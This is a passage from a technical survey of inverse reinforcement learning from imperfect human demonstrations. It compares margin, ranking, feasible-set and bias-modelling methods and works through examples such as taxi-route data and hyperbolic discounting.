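Comparing maximum entropy IRL with linear maximum margin planning is informative because both learn a linear reward. With 640 demonstrations, the margin method's loss is 2.4 times as large, and hardly different from its loss with 10. Lee and colleagues say they sampled these demonstrations from the optimal policy, in which case the demonstrator's mistakes cannot explain the gap. However, their general model of a demonstrator is random, as in GPIRL, so "optimal" may refer to that model, and the demonstrations may contain some mistakes.

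In 2013, Choi and Kim found BNP-FIRL about equal to GPIRL, but here its loss is 16 to 128 times as large as GPIRL's. The number of features does not explain the difference, because Choi and Kim's four-colour experiment also had 128 yes-or-no features. A shortage of data is an unlikely cause, because BNP-FIRL's loss barely changes between 10 and 640 demonstrations. Its sampling algorithm may not have found the right conjunctions, perhaps because of its settings or too short a run. The ranking of these methods can therefore depend heavily on who runs them.

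Lee and colleagues took their demonstrations of what not to do from a demonstrator who maximised the reverse of the true reward. Replacing 30 per cent of the ordinary demonstrations with these roughly halved the loss of a modified maximum margin planner, from 32.63 to 16.57 with 640 demonstrations.

The benefit of covering low-reward cells complicates any test of noise. A demonstrator who makes mistakes visits more of the map, so noise can add useful information about the surroundings as well as misleading actions. An experiment that compares only final scores measures the combined effect.

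### Taxi drivers in San Francisco

Choi and Kim also tested BNP-FIRL on professional drivers' behaviour, using GPS records of 500 trips by 10 taxis in San Francisco. The trips covered 1,137 miles on a network of 20,531 road segments. The atomic features described road type, speed limit, number of lanes, whether the road was one-way, and turn angle.

They trained each method on four-fifths of the data at a time and tested it on the rest. Turn accuracy is the share of correct choices at intersections, and route accuracy is the share of the distance on the correct roads. The table gives both as percentages.

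| Method | Turns | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.06 | 32.91 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 80.27 | 42.80 |
| Weights set by counting how often drivers used each feature | 83.79 | 43.42 |
| Bayesian IRL, most probable reward | 84.97 | 46.87 |
| BNP-FIRL, average reward | 86.28 | 48.70 |

BNP-FIRL predicted 86.28 per cent of turns correctly, compared with 80.27 per cent for maximum entropy IRL. Constructing features seems to explain only a small part of this gap. Bayesian IRL uses the same model of the driver's choices as BNP-FIRL but only the atomic features, and it reached 84.97 per cent. That leaves about 1.3 of the 6 percentage points for the constructed features and any benefit from averaging many rewards. This 1.3-point difference is about twice its standard error.

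Maximum entropy IRL did worse on turns than simply counting features. It also did worse than Bayesian IRL. Ziebart and colleagues found the reverse with taxis in Pittsburgh, where maximum entropy IRL slightly outperformed an action-level model. The two studies used different features and selected trips differently, so neither shows conclusively which model describes taxi drivers better.

Most of the constructed features are easy to understand. The largest penalty is for hard left turns. The next largest applies to most turns on highways but not to soft right turns, which drivers use to reach an exit. The drivers also seemed to prefer primary streets and roads with speed limits of 20 to 30 miles per hour over highways. Choi and Kim attribute this to the short trips, which averaged 2.27 miles.

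The taxi experiments did not test FIRL or GPIRL. Each trip has its own destination and therefore its own MDP, and Choi and Kim found no straightforward way to make either method learn one reward from many MDPs. They did not test a margin method either, although maximum margin planning and LEARCH would have been natural candidates because they can learn from many maps with different goals.

Expected value difference can't be computed for taxi drivers because nobody knows their true reward, so the test measures only how accurately a method predicts what they do. If many drivers habitually take a slow road by mistake, a method scores higher for learning to prefer that road.

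### What a clean experiment would vary

An experiment would have to change only the assumption of an optimal demonstrator to measure how much that assumption hurts. GPIRL and FIRL treat mistakes differently, but they also represent the reward differently. GPIRL uses a smooth function of all the features, while FIRL uses a tree with one leaf per state. Either difference could explain a gap between their scores.

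A better design would combine one way of constructing features, such as FIRL's trees, with each of three rules for fitting the demonstrations: strict conditions, conditions with slack, and a Boltzmann likelihood. Each version would receive the same maps and features. It would learn first from an optimal demonstrator and then from demonstrators with different rates and patterns of mistakes, including some whose mistakes don't fit the Boltzmann model.

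The relevant result is how much each version's loss increases when the mistakes appear. Suppose the strict version's expected value difference rises from 8 to 15, while the Boltzmann version's rises from 7 to 9. The gap between them with the noisy demonstrator is 6, but 1 point of that gap was there without any mistakes, so the other 5 reflect how the two rules handle noise.

A noisy demonstrator visits extra states, so the experiment should also keep the visited states the same. This is fairly easy in Objectworld because any move can slip in a different direction. An experimenter could record an optimal path and then replace some of the chosen actions with wrong ones without changing the cells on the path. A separate run could let the mistakes change the path as they normally would.

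Repeating the experiments with only the two relevant features would show how much the distractors matter. If strict FIRL handled noise well without distractors but badly with 766 of them, the damage would come from the combination of noise and distractors.

Silver and colleagues used a similar design, testing LEARCH's ordinary and normalised updates on both planner-made and hand-drawn paths. The two versions differed only in the update, so the result is stronger evidence that human imprecision harms a margin method than anything in the 2011 comparison, although it covers only one kind of error.

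## Can a method keep the margin without an optimal demonstrator?

The margin in MMPBoost, LEARCH and FIRL favours whatever the demonstrator did, including mistakes. A margin can instead separate a better demonstrator from a worse one, and a constraint can limit how far a demonstrator falls short of the optimum. These changes weaken the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal, but they require other information.

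### Boosting without a planner

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, kept the margin and the boosting but removed the planner. Their method, RCAL, learns a score q(s, a) for each action in each state, and the demonstrated action should score at least 1 more than any other. The objective averages the shortfalls over the N recorded steps:

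J(q) = (1/N) Σᵢ { maxₐ [q(sᵢ, a) + l(sᵢ, a)] − q(sᵢ, aᵢ) }

Here l is 0 for the demonstrated action aᵢ and 1 for the others. On its own, this is ordinary classification, which ignores where each action leads. RCAL therefore adds a penalty over M recorded transitions:

(λ/M) Σⱼ | q(sⱼ, aⱼ) − γ max_b q(s′ⱼ, b) |

If the scores are the values of optimal behaviour, the expression between the bars estimates the reward for that step. The penalty thus favours scores that imply a reward of zero almost everywhere. The transitions can come from random behaviour, so they don't require more demonstrations. Each round of boosting adds a small classification tree to q, so nobody has to choose features. The objective is not convex, so RCAL may stop at a local optimum.

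On a simulated highway, Piot and colleagues gave RCAL some optimal drives and 100 short random ones. With 30 trees, it did about as well as another IRL method with 3,645 features. RCAL also did best on 100 randomly generated MDPs.

However, RCAL still assumes an optimal demonstrator. The paper describes the expert as "supposed to act optimally", and every expert in its tests did. The penalty would also give little protection against mistakes. Raising the score of a mistaken action by one unit reduces J by 1/N until the margin is met. If M = N, the same change adds at most about 0.2/N to the penalty at the paper's setting of λ = 0.1. Fitting the mistake therefore reduces the sum of J and the penalty whenever a tree can isolate it.

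### Minimising the loss itself

The margin objective is an upper limit on the loss that the robot's own path incurs. Doerr, Ratliff and colleagues (2015), in *Direct Loss Minimization Inverse Optimal Control*, discard this limit and minimise the loss directly:

minimise Σᵢ Lᵢ(p(w))

where p(w) is the path that the planner chooses with weights w.

With this change, training no longer keeps lowering the cost of the uniform field that a demonstrator crossed in 12 cells instead of 10. The direct loss depends only on the path the planner picks, and that path is the same for every positive cost. At the junction where the demonstrator took route A eight times and B twice, any reward that favours A has a loss of 2 and any reward that favours B has a loss of 8. Minimising the loss therefore still favours A, but it no longer determines how large the difference in reward between A and B should be.

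The direct loss is also harder to minimise because it stays constant until the planner switches paths, then jumps. Doerr and colleagues use a search method that tries many sets of weights, runs the planner with each and moves towards the best. This was practical for their robot arm, which had at most 25 cost terms, but it would be much harder for a cost function made of hundreds of trees.

The main benefit is being able to apply the loss only to the trusted part of a demonstration. Moving a robot arm by hand produces jerky motion, so in one experiment people sketched the path of the hand around an obstacle instead. The learned weights reproduced held-out sketches better than random weights did. In another, the demonstrations were only grasp points on three objects, each 60 centimetres tall. The robot learned a full reaching motion and matched the grasp points to within a few millimetres.

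A sketch doesn't specify how the elbow should move, so Doerr and colleagues added a penalty for raising it. They suggest that a designer could also start with a strong imitation term and gradually remove it, leaving only a measure of success at the task. The demonstrator's mistakes would then stop mattering, but the designer would have to write that measure by hand, which IRL was meant to avoid. Without it, copying the demonstration, including any mistakes in the part the loss covers, still gives the lowest possible loss.

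### Margins between demonstrators

If someone can say which demonstrators are better, none of them has to be optimal. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, sort demonstrators into ranks and place a margin between each rank and the next. If μ is a demonstrator's list of feature expectations, the method solves

maximise Σᵣ (bᵣ − aᵣ) − C × (total slack)

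subject to w·μ ≤ aᵣ for everyone in rank r, w·μ ≥ bᵣ for everyone in the next rank up, and ‖w‖ ≤ 1. Slack allows some demonstrators to violate these limits. The programme never has to solve an MDP, because it compares only recorded behaviour.

Suppose someone ranks three drivers from best to worst. All three accumulate 5 units of "fast, no police", and they accumulate 1, 3 and 5 units of "fast and police near", respectively. The widest margins come from a weight of −1 on "fast and police near" and 0 on the other feature, which gives scores of −1, −3 and −5. The optimal policy under this reward never speeds past police, although even the best driver sometimes does. Speed doesn't affect the reward when no police are near, because a ranking only gives information about features on which the ranked drivers differ.

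Worse demonstrators can also provide information about the reward that an optimal one doesn't. Suppose three routes are worth 1, 0 and −100. An optimal demonstrator always takes the first, so a reward that treats the other two as equal still explains the demonstration. Castro and colleagues built a 16 by 16 grid in which even rows were better than odd ones, but the optimal policy did not reflect this difference. Using four ranks, their method earned a share of the optimal return at least 20 per cent higher than Abbeel and Ng's algorithm did. They report similar results against maximum margin planning.

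They then applied the method to taxis in Hangzhou, ranking drivers by how much of the day they spent without a passenger. The learned reward was high at the airport, even though the top drivers did not go there especially often, and low on mountain roads. These values are plausible, but the paper doesn't test whether following the reward would help a driver find passengers. Castro wrote the paper in 2011 and posted it in 2019 with a note that it was not ready to submit for review.

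The taxi ranking relied on an outside measure of success. When the researchers tried to learn good routes instead, they had trouble finding a reliable ranking. Removing drivers with large slack improved the results, but large slack can also mean the features are inadequate.

### Doing better than the best demonstration

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, replaced the fixed margin between ranks with a smooth penalty. Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network to give better recordings a higher total reward. Each pair of recordings adds

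log(1 + exp(R(worse) − R(better)))

to the loss. With a gap of 1 in the right direction, the loss is 0.31, and with a gap of 3 it is 0.05. The formula is a Boltzmann model of the person who ranks the recordings, so it says nothing about how the demonstrator chose actions.

The demonstrations came from partly trained programs. In three simulated robot tasks, Brown and colleagues saved a program at regular points during its training and kept only the 9 to 40 worst recordings. Across these tasks and a set of Atari games, T-REX often more than doubled the best demonstration's score. In the robot tasks, the ranking came from the true reward, so it was always correct, but T-REX tolerated considerable ranking noise in other tests. It could also learn from recordings of a program improving, using their order as a rough ranking.

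*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removes the need for human rankings. Its method, D-REX, trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then runs that policy with increasing amounts of random noise. It ranks the noisier trajectories lower and passes the ranked trajectories to T-REX. This requires the demonstrator to be better than random and each increase in noise to make behaviour worse. The resulting policies could significantly outperform the demonstrator.

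The paper also proves when a learner must beat its demonstrator. If the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, a sufficient condition is

V(π*) − V(demonstrator) > e + 2 × (largest reward error) / (1 − γ)

where e is the largest difference between the feature expectations of the optimal policy and the learned one. With γ = 0.9 and a reward error of at most 0.1 in any state, the last term is 2. The optimal driver in the police example has a value of 5, so if e is negligible, the guarantee covers only demonstrators worth less than 3. A learner might still surpass a better driver, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

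Brown and colleagues also calculate how quickly comparisons narrow down the possible rewards. If each comparison imposed a random constraint on the weights, seven would rule out 99 per cent of them. Real comparisons are not random, and two that involve the same feature differences rule out little more than one does.

### Inconsistent recordings and Ng and Russell's programme

Zhu and colleagues, who revived Ng and Russell's approach in 2025, fit a separate reward to each segment of an inconsistent recording. Within each segment, they apply the optimality conditions only to the states the demonstrator visited, using the matching parts of the transition tables.

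They tested this on a simulated snake that chased a reward around a 48 by 48 grid. The recording contained 2,022 actions, and the reward moved 48 times. The method found the location of the reward in every segment and predicted 94 per cent of the snake's actions, in under half a second of computing time. However, the researchers gave the algorithm the times when the reward moved, which another method would have to find in practice.

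The snake changed its goal, but it was not making mistakes. If the driver at the junction took B by accident and that visit were put in a separate segment, the method would treat the accident as a change of goal and produce one reward that favours A and another that favours B. If both choices fell in the same segment, they would conflict as before, because the programme is set up for one action per state. The 2025 version therefore allows the demonstrator to have more than one goal, but still assumes optimal behaviour towards each.

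### Every reward that fits

Feasible-set methods describe all the rewards consistent with the data instead of choosing one at the start. This makes it possible to see how much each demonstrator contributes.

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, assume one optimal expert and several others whose shortfall is known to be limited. A reward must make the first expert optimal, and for every other expert i it must satisfy

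V(optimal expert) − V(expert i) ≤ ξᵢ in every state

where ξᵢ is the known limit. This works like a margin in reverse. Maximum margin planning requires an alternative to be worse by *at least* some amount, whereas here the alternative can be worse by *at most* ξᵢ.

In their two-state example, the optimal expert takes an action with reward r₁ and a second expert takes a different action with reward r₂, where both rewards are between 0 and 1. The optimal expert's choice shows that r₁ ≥ r₂. If the second expert is known to be within 0.2 of optimal, then r₁ − r₂ is at most 0.2, which leaves 36 per cent of the reward pairs that satisfy r₁ ≥ r₂. The second expert is most informative when it acts differently from the optimal one but does nearly as well. It adds nothing if it behaves exactly like the optimal expert, or if the limit on how far it can fall short is very loose.

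Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating this smaller set takes at least as much data as estimating the set for a single expert. It can take much more if the suboptimal experts rarely choose some of their actions. Their approach also still requires one demonstrator to be optimal.

### Dropping the optimal demonstrator

In May 2026, Kim and colleagues removed that requirement. They describe each demonstrator k by an occupancy measure dₖ, which gives the share of discounted time spent on each state-action pair. The rewards are non-negative and add up to 1 over all pairs. The suboptimality of behaviour d under reward r is

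SubOpt(r, d) = (highest r·d′ that any behaviour d′ can achieve) − r·d

Someone must declare a limit εₖ on each demonstrator's suboptimality. The feasible set then contains every reward r for which

SubOpt(r, dₖ) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k

These conditions are linear once the programme includes a value v(s) for each state. Each v(s) must be at least r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] for every action a, much like FIRL's condition for states without a demonstration. 1 − γ times the average starting value can exceed r·dₖ by at most εₖ.

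Let g be the reward for A minus the reward for B at the junction. A demonstrator who takes A 80 per cent of the time falls short of the optimal reward by an average of 0.2g if A is better and 0.8|g| if B is better.

| Declared limit ε | Feasible values of g |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 only |
| 0.1 | −0.125 to 0.5 |
| 0.2 | −0.25 to 1 |
| 0.8 | −1 to 1 (every reward) |

If the true gap is 1, the demonstrator's real suboptimality is 0.2. Declaring a limit of 0.1 would exclude the true reward, and a limit of 0.8 would exclude no rewards. Even the correct limit of 0.2 allows some rewards under which B is better.

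#### What the theorems guarantee

Adding a demonstrator cannot enlarge the set of possible rewards if the earlier limits stay the same. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator's limit is less than α/Z, where Z is the number of state-action pairs the earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of time the new one spends outside those pairs. A reward that is equal on all Z pairs and zero elsewhere makes every earlier demonstrator optimal. The new demonstrator loses α/Z under that reward, so a smaller limit excludes that reward. With Z = 50 and α = 0.2, the condition holds for any limit below 0.004. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a looser limit may still exclude other rewards.

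Two further theorems bound the "gap" of the set, which is the largest suboptimality that any feasible reward assigns to truly optimal behaviour d*. Both assume that the declared limits do not exclude the true reward. The first shows that the gap is at most ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε, where d is any demonstrator's behaviour and ε is that demonstrator's declared limit. The same bound holds for any weighted mixture of demonstrators, with their limits averaged using the same weights. The bound is useful when the demonstrators, or some mixture of them, come close to optimal behaviour.

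The other theorem allows every demonstrator to be far from optimal. Take any reward r̃ that makes d* suboptimal by more than δ. The theorem requires a reward r′ under which d* is optimal, and a demonstrator k whose suboptimality under r′ is within δ of the declared limit. Moving from r′ to r̃ must also increase the advantage of d* over that demonstrator. The proof splits the demonstrator's suboptimality into three parts:

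SubOpt(r̃, dₖ) = SubOpt(r̃, d*) + (r̃ − r′)·(d* − dₖ) + SubOpt(r′, dₖ)

The first part is more than δ, the second is positive, and the third is at least εₖ − δ. Their sum exceeds εₖ, so demonstrator k rules out r̃. If such a demonstrator exists for every bad reward, the gap is at most δ.

The last part shows that a demonstrator excludes bad rewards only if the declared limit is nearly exact under some reward that makes d* optimal. A generous guess satisfies the assumption about the true reward but may still leave the set of rewards too large to be useful.

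#### Choosing a reward from the set

A constant reward satisfies every limit, so the method needs another rule for choosing among the feasible rewards. Kim and colleagues use a baseline policy that they expect to be much worse than the demonstrators, such as random behaviour. They pick the feasible reward that gives the demonstrators the largest average advantage over this baseline. At the junction, with a limit of 0.2 and a baseline that chooses by coin toss, this rule selects g = 1, which favours A.

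They also describe two ways to restore margins. If demonstrator i is known to outperform demonstrator j by at least some positive amount, the designer can require the reward to reproduce that difference, which excludes constant rewards. The designer can also impose a margin against state-action pairs that no demonstrator visited. This second margin resembles the original one, but it no longer favours each demonstrated action over every alternative.

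#### Experiments with partial knowledge

The first experiment used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, which move the agent to another cell. In one version, demonstrator k knew the correct action at the first k portals, so demonstrator 20 was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew about only one portal. The researchers recorded 100 paths per demonstrator and set every limit to 0.1. The table shows how suboptimal the truly optimal behaviour is under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

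| Demonstrators and method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge, feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge, maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each, feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each, maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The third row matters most because no single demonstrator knew the whole task. The feasible-set method combined the demonstrators' partial knowledge, while maximum entropy IRL hardly improved with more demonstrators.

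The baseline rule must have contributed to this success, because the feasible set alone allows worse rewards than the ones chosen. Mixing any reward, at 10 per cent weight, with a constant reward divides every suboptimality by ten. Since suboptimality never exceeds 1, such a mixture always satisfies limits of 0.1. Mixing in the worst maximum entropy reward in the table this way would therefore give a feasible reward, but one that makes optimal behaviour suboptimal by about 0.06, which is worse than the chosen rewards did.

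The second experiment fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score solutions to arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to simple tools. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The test measured how often the model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool. The rate was 63.7 per cent for the feasible-set method with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32.3 per cent.

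Here the baseline gave the feasible-set method a large advantage. It was a solution with "unknown" in place of every tool, which is the mistake the demonstrators made. By comparing the demonstrators with this baseline, the learner can infer that writing "unknown" earns no credit. Maximum entropy IRL lacked this information and learned to imitate the mistake.

Kim and colleagues also prove that maximum entropy IRL can fail when good demonstrators are outnumbered. Suppose one person takes A 99 per cent of the time, with a declared limit of 0.01, and nine people always take B, with limits of 1. The nine add no constraint, so a feasible reward can favour B by only about 0.01. Maximum entropy IRL with the same β for everyone favours B as strongly as the reward scale allows. A lower β for the nine would help, but however small that β is, as long as it is fixed and positive, enough bad demonstrators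 can outweigh the good one. The paper's example against ranking methods is less persuasive, because its rankings never compare the best demonstrator with the mediocre ones.

Rankings are practical because people can often tell which of two drives was better without knowing by how much. The declared limits require a number for each demonstrator, measured against an optimum that nobody has seen. When these numbers are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring validation performance. If validation only measures agreement with more recordings from the same people, it will favour limits that reproduce their mistakes, so the designer again needs an outside measure of success.

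## What if people err systematically?

The suboptimality limits that Kim and colleagues use restrict the size of a demonstrator's mistakes but not their direction. Random slips go in different directions, so more recordings dilute them. A systematic error goes the same way each time a situation recurs, so more recordings make it look more deliberate. For example, a procrastinator puts off the same chores every week, someone with a false belief acts on it until something corrects it, and a person who plans only a few steps ahead keeps missing rewards further away.

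### A false belief that looks like a preference

Suppose a driver can get home in 8 minutes by the main road or in 10 by the river road. The driver cares only about time, and each minute has a reward of −1. But the driver remembers old roadworks and believes the main road takes 12 minutes. The driver takes the river road on nine evenings out of ten.

The main road is actually better by 2. A margin method with slack gives an estimate that the river road is better by 1, and the softmax likelihood gives an estimate that it is better by ln 9, or about 2.2. A Boltzmann-rational driver with this false belief and β = 1 would take the river road on 88 per cent of evenings, so after a thousand evenings the softmax estimate would settle at about 2 in favour of the river road, which is the right size but the wrong sign.

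The reward the learner infers from this depends on its features. If travel time is the only feature, the softmax fit gives every extra minute a bonus of 1.1, as if the driver preferred longer trips. With a second feature for roads beside a river, the learner can keep the correct penalty of 1 per minute and add a bonus of 4.2 for the river, but a car with that reward would take longer routes to follow rivers.

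### Building the bias into the model

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of procrastination and temptation. Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the bias. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55. If both payments are thirty days further away, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger one but changes their mind when the day comes. Ordinary discounting by a factor γ never causes this reversal, because the extra thirty days multiply both values by the same amount.

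One example is a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. A "naive" planner sets off for the café, passes a donut shop on the way and gives in to temptation. A "sophisticated" planner foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. An optimal planner would take neither route, but would go straight to either the nearer donut shop or the café.

The algorithm uses Bayes' theorem to jointly infer preferences, beliefs, the strength of discounting and the amount of random noise. In one test, the agent ended up at the donut shop twice and at the café once. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version that did not model time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the café trip as noise.

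Evans and his co-authors then showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the café. This is weak support, since the stated margin of error of 7 points includes an even split. In another experiment, 120 people who knew the agent had accurate beliefs rated temptation as the best explanation of these detours. The participants were judging diagrams of an invented agent, so the experiments test whether the algorithm reasons as people do, but can't show that it recovers anyone's real preferences.

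The designer also has to choose the right bias to model. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an algorithm that assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

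### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone, however much of it is observed, cannot reveal both a person's biases and their reward. They use the term planner, written p, for the process that turns a reward R into a policy p(R). The planner contains all of the person's skill, false beliefs and biases. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward from it.

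Suppose the driver now takes the river road every time. All of these pairs explain that:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the best route but believes the main road takes 12 minutes | −1 per minute |
| Picks the worst route and believes the main road takes 12 minutes | +1 per minute |
| Takes the river road whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver does, 0 otherwise |
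| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the driver does, 0 otherwise |

The construction works for any behaviour and any reward, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed policy. Watching the driver in more situations doesn't help, since each such pair of planner and reward can cover every situation. If every reward remains possible, then whatever a machine does on the driver's behalf, its loss under some reward is at least half the worst possible loss.

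Scientists usually choose among explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they argue in three steps that this doesn't help:

1. Applying a planner to its reward takes one short instruction, so the policy can't be much more complex than any pair that produces it.
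2. The last three pairs in the table add only a few instructions to the policy itself, so they are close to the simplest possible.
3. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex than these.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first two steps for any programming language in which the basic operations are short. The third is a conjecture, which they support by pointing out that a reasonable pair has to specify how biased each decision is, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that centuries of work have produced no simple way to separate motives from mistakes.

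One reply is that these points show only that the reasonable pair is complex. It could still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour if people work roughly like planners with goals. Similarly, a physicist could put the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. But the comparison is limited because physicists mainly want to predict events, and every pair in the table predicts the driver's behaviour equally well. Someone who wants to help the driver also has to decide which part of the behaviour to serve and which to correct.

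The second row of the table is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program only slightly longer. Even if the true pair is the simplest, the reversed pair is almost as simple, and the choice of programming language can outweigh the difference between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an algorithm needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about motives and rationality that don't come from observation. Assuming that people usually do better than the worst possible choice would exclude the second row. Evidence other than behaviour may also help. In an appendix, they imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want to win and trust her cards, or she may want her opponent to win and trust his confident manner. Inspecting how she reached her decision could distinguish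 these opposite motives, provided the inspector knew what each part of her reasoning stood for.

### How wrong can the assumed model be?

Margin and probabilistic methods avoid this ambiguity by fixing the planner in advance. FIRL assumes an optimal planner, and Bayesian IRL assumes a Boltzmann-rational one. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies how far a real demonstrator can depart from the assumed planner before the learned reward becomes wrong.

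Let f be the assumed behaviour model and g the demonstrator's actual behaviour, each a function from rewards to policies. With unlimited data, the algorithm receives g(R*), where R* is the true reward, and returns some reward R for which f(R) = g(R*). The model f is robust to g if every such R is equivalent to R*. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that the algorithm returns a reward equivalent to R* when f is correct, and that f can produce every policy that g can.

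Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether two reward functions are equivalent. The weaker one requires them to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger one requires them to give the same ranking of all policies.

| Assumed model | Which errors in the model leave the optimal policies right? | Which leave the whole ranking right? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the best actions are the most frequent in every state and every action sometimes occurs | Only a wrong β |
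| Maximum causal entropy (the soft Bellman model) | No simple condition | Only a wrong noise setting |

The river driver breaks the condition for the Boltzmann model by taking the main road less often even though it is the better choice. A milder bias would still meet the condition. A Boltzmann-rational driver who believed the main road took 9.5 minutes would take it 62 per cent of the time. The learner would estimate the main road's advantage at 0.5 instead of 2, but would still choose the right road.

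The condition also covers much of the random noise in Choi and Kim's experiments, because wherever one action was best, it remained by far the most frequent. BNP-FIRL uses the Boltzmann likelihood, while GPIRL uses the soft Bellman likelihood, under which a demonstrator may take a worse action more often than a better one, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. In the earlier example with three routes, raising the separate route's reward by 0.1 makes it the best, but the soft model still gives the fork a probability of 64 per cent. This may partly explain why BNP-FIRL beat GPIRL on Choi and Kim's noisy demonstrations, although the theorem assumes unlimited data and does not restrict the form of the reward.

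These theorems don't cover margin methods with slack, which can give different results from the softmax when there are more than two options. With two routes, minimising slack scores the more frequent one higher, as maximising the softmax likelihood does. But if a demonstrator takes three routes 4, 3 and 3 times, scoring them equally gives each choice a slack of 1, for a total of 10. Scoring the first route higher by a small amount t changes the total to 4(1 − t) + 6(1 + t) = 10 + 2t, so a tie has less slack. Maximising the softmax likelihood still scores the first route highest. With more than two options, the margin method may therefore identify the best action only if the demonstrator chooses it more than half the time.

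#### Small errors with large effects

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. The river driver's false belief is such an error, since the driver plans with one set of travel times and the learner assumes another. In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount factor need not lead to a nearly correct reward, though they had expected in 2022 that it would.

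*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor γ can produce a distance of about 0.5 between two rewards, on a scale where 0 means that they rank all policies identically and 1 is the maximum. Skalse and Abate describe rewards this far apart as nearly unrelated. The cause is the term γE[h(s′)] − h(s), where h assigns a number to each state. Adding this term to a reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged only when γ is correct. If the learner uses 0.9 and the true value is 0.91, a penalty of 0.01 × h(s′) remains for entering state s′, which is 10 when h(s′) is 1,000.

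They also prove that a tiny change in the observed policy can mean a very different reward. At a junction, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 picks route A only half a percentage point more often when it is better by 0.01 (50.25 per cent) than when it is worse by 0.01 (49.75 per cent).

These are worst cases. In the junction example, the demonstrator hardly cares which route is better, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. A learner that penalizes large rewards would also be unlikely to return one with h = 1,000. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the allowed rewards may avoid some of these failures, as long as the true reward is still allowed.

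### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrator's planner instead of choosing a bias in advance. They trained a neural network to turn a map and a reward into a policy, then searched for the reward that made the network reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way on similar maps. In one version, they also assumed that the learner knows the true reward on some of the maps. For example, if the learner knew that the river driver's employer paid only for minutes saved, the river trips would reveal the false belief. In the other version, they assumed instead that the demonstrator is close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner.

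The tests used 8,000 simulated demonstrations on 14 by 14 grids. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that a machine earned by planning with the learned reward.

| Demonstrator | Network trained on optimal behaviour | Network trained on Boltzmann behaviour | Network trained on this demonstrator, some rewards known | Exact rational planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 98.1 |
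| Naive about temptation | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 96.1 |
| Short planning horizon | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 97.5 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 8.7 |
| Naive, with Boltzmann noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 47.7 |
| Average of all 12 demonstrators | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner gave the best average. The version without known rewards averaged 86.4 per cent, but only 2.6 per cent when the network didn't start from optimal behaviour. One would expect this drop from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

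Shah and colleagues stress that using a network at all worsens the result. With an optimal demonstrator, replacing the network with an exact planner raised the result from about 87 to 98 per cent. This gain was larger than the usual gain from learning the bias of a demonstrator with no random noise.

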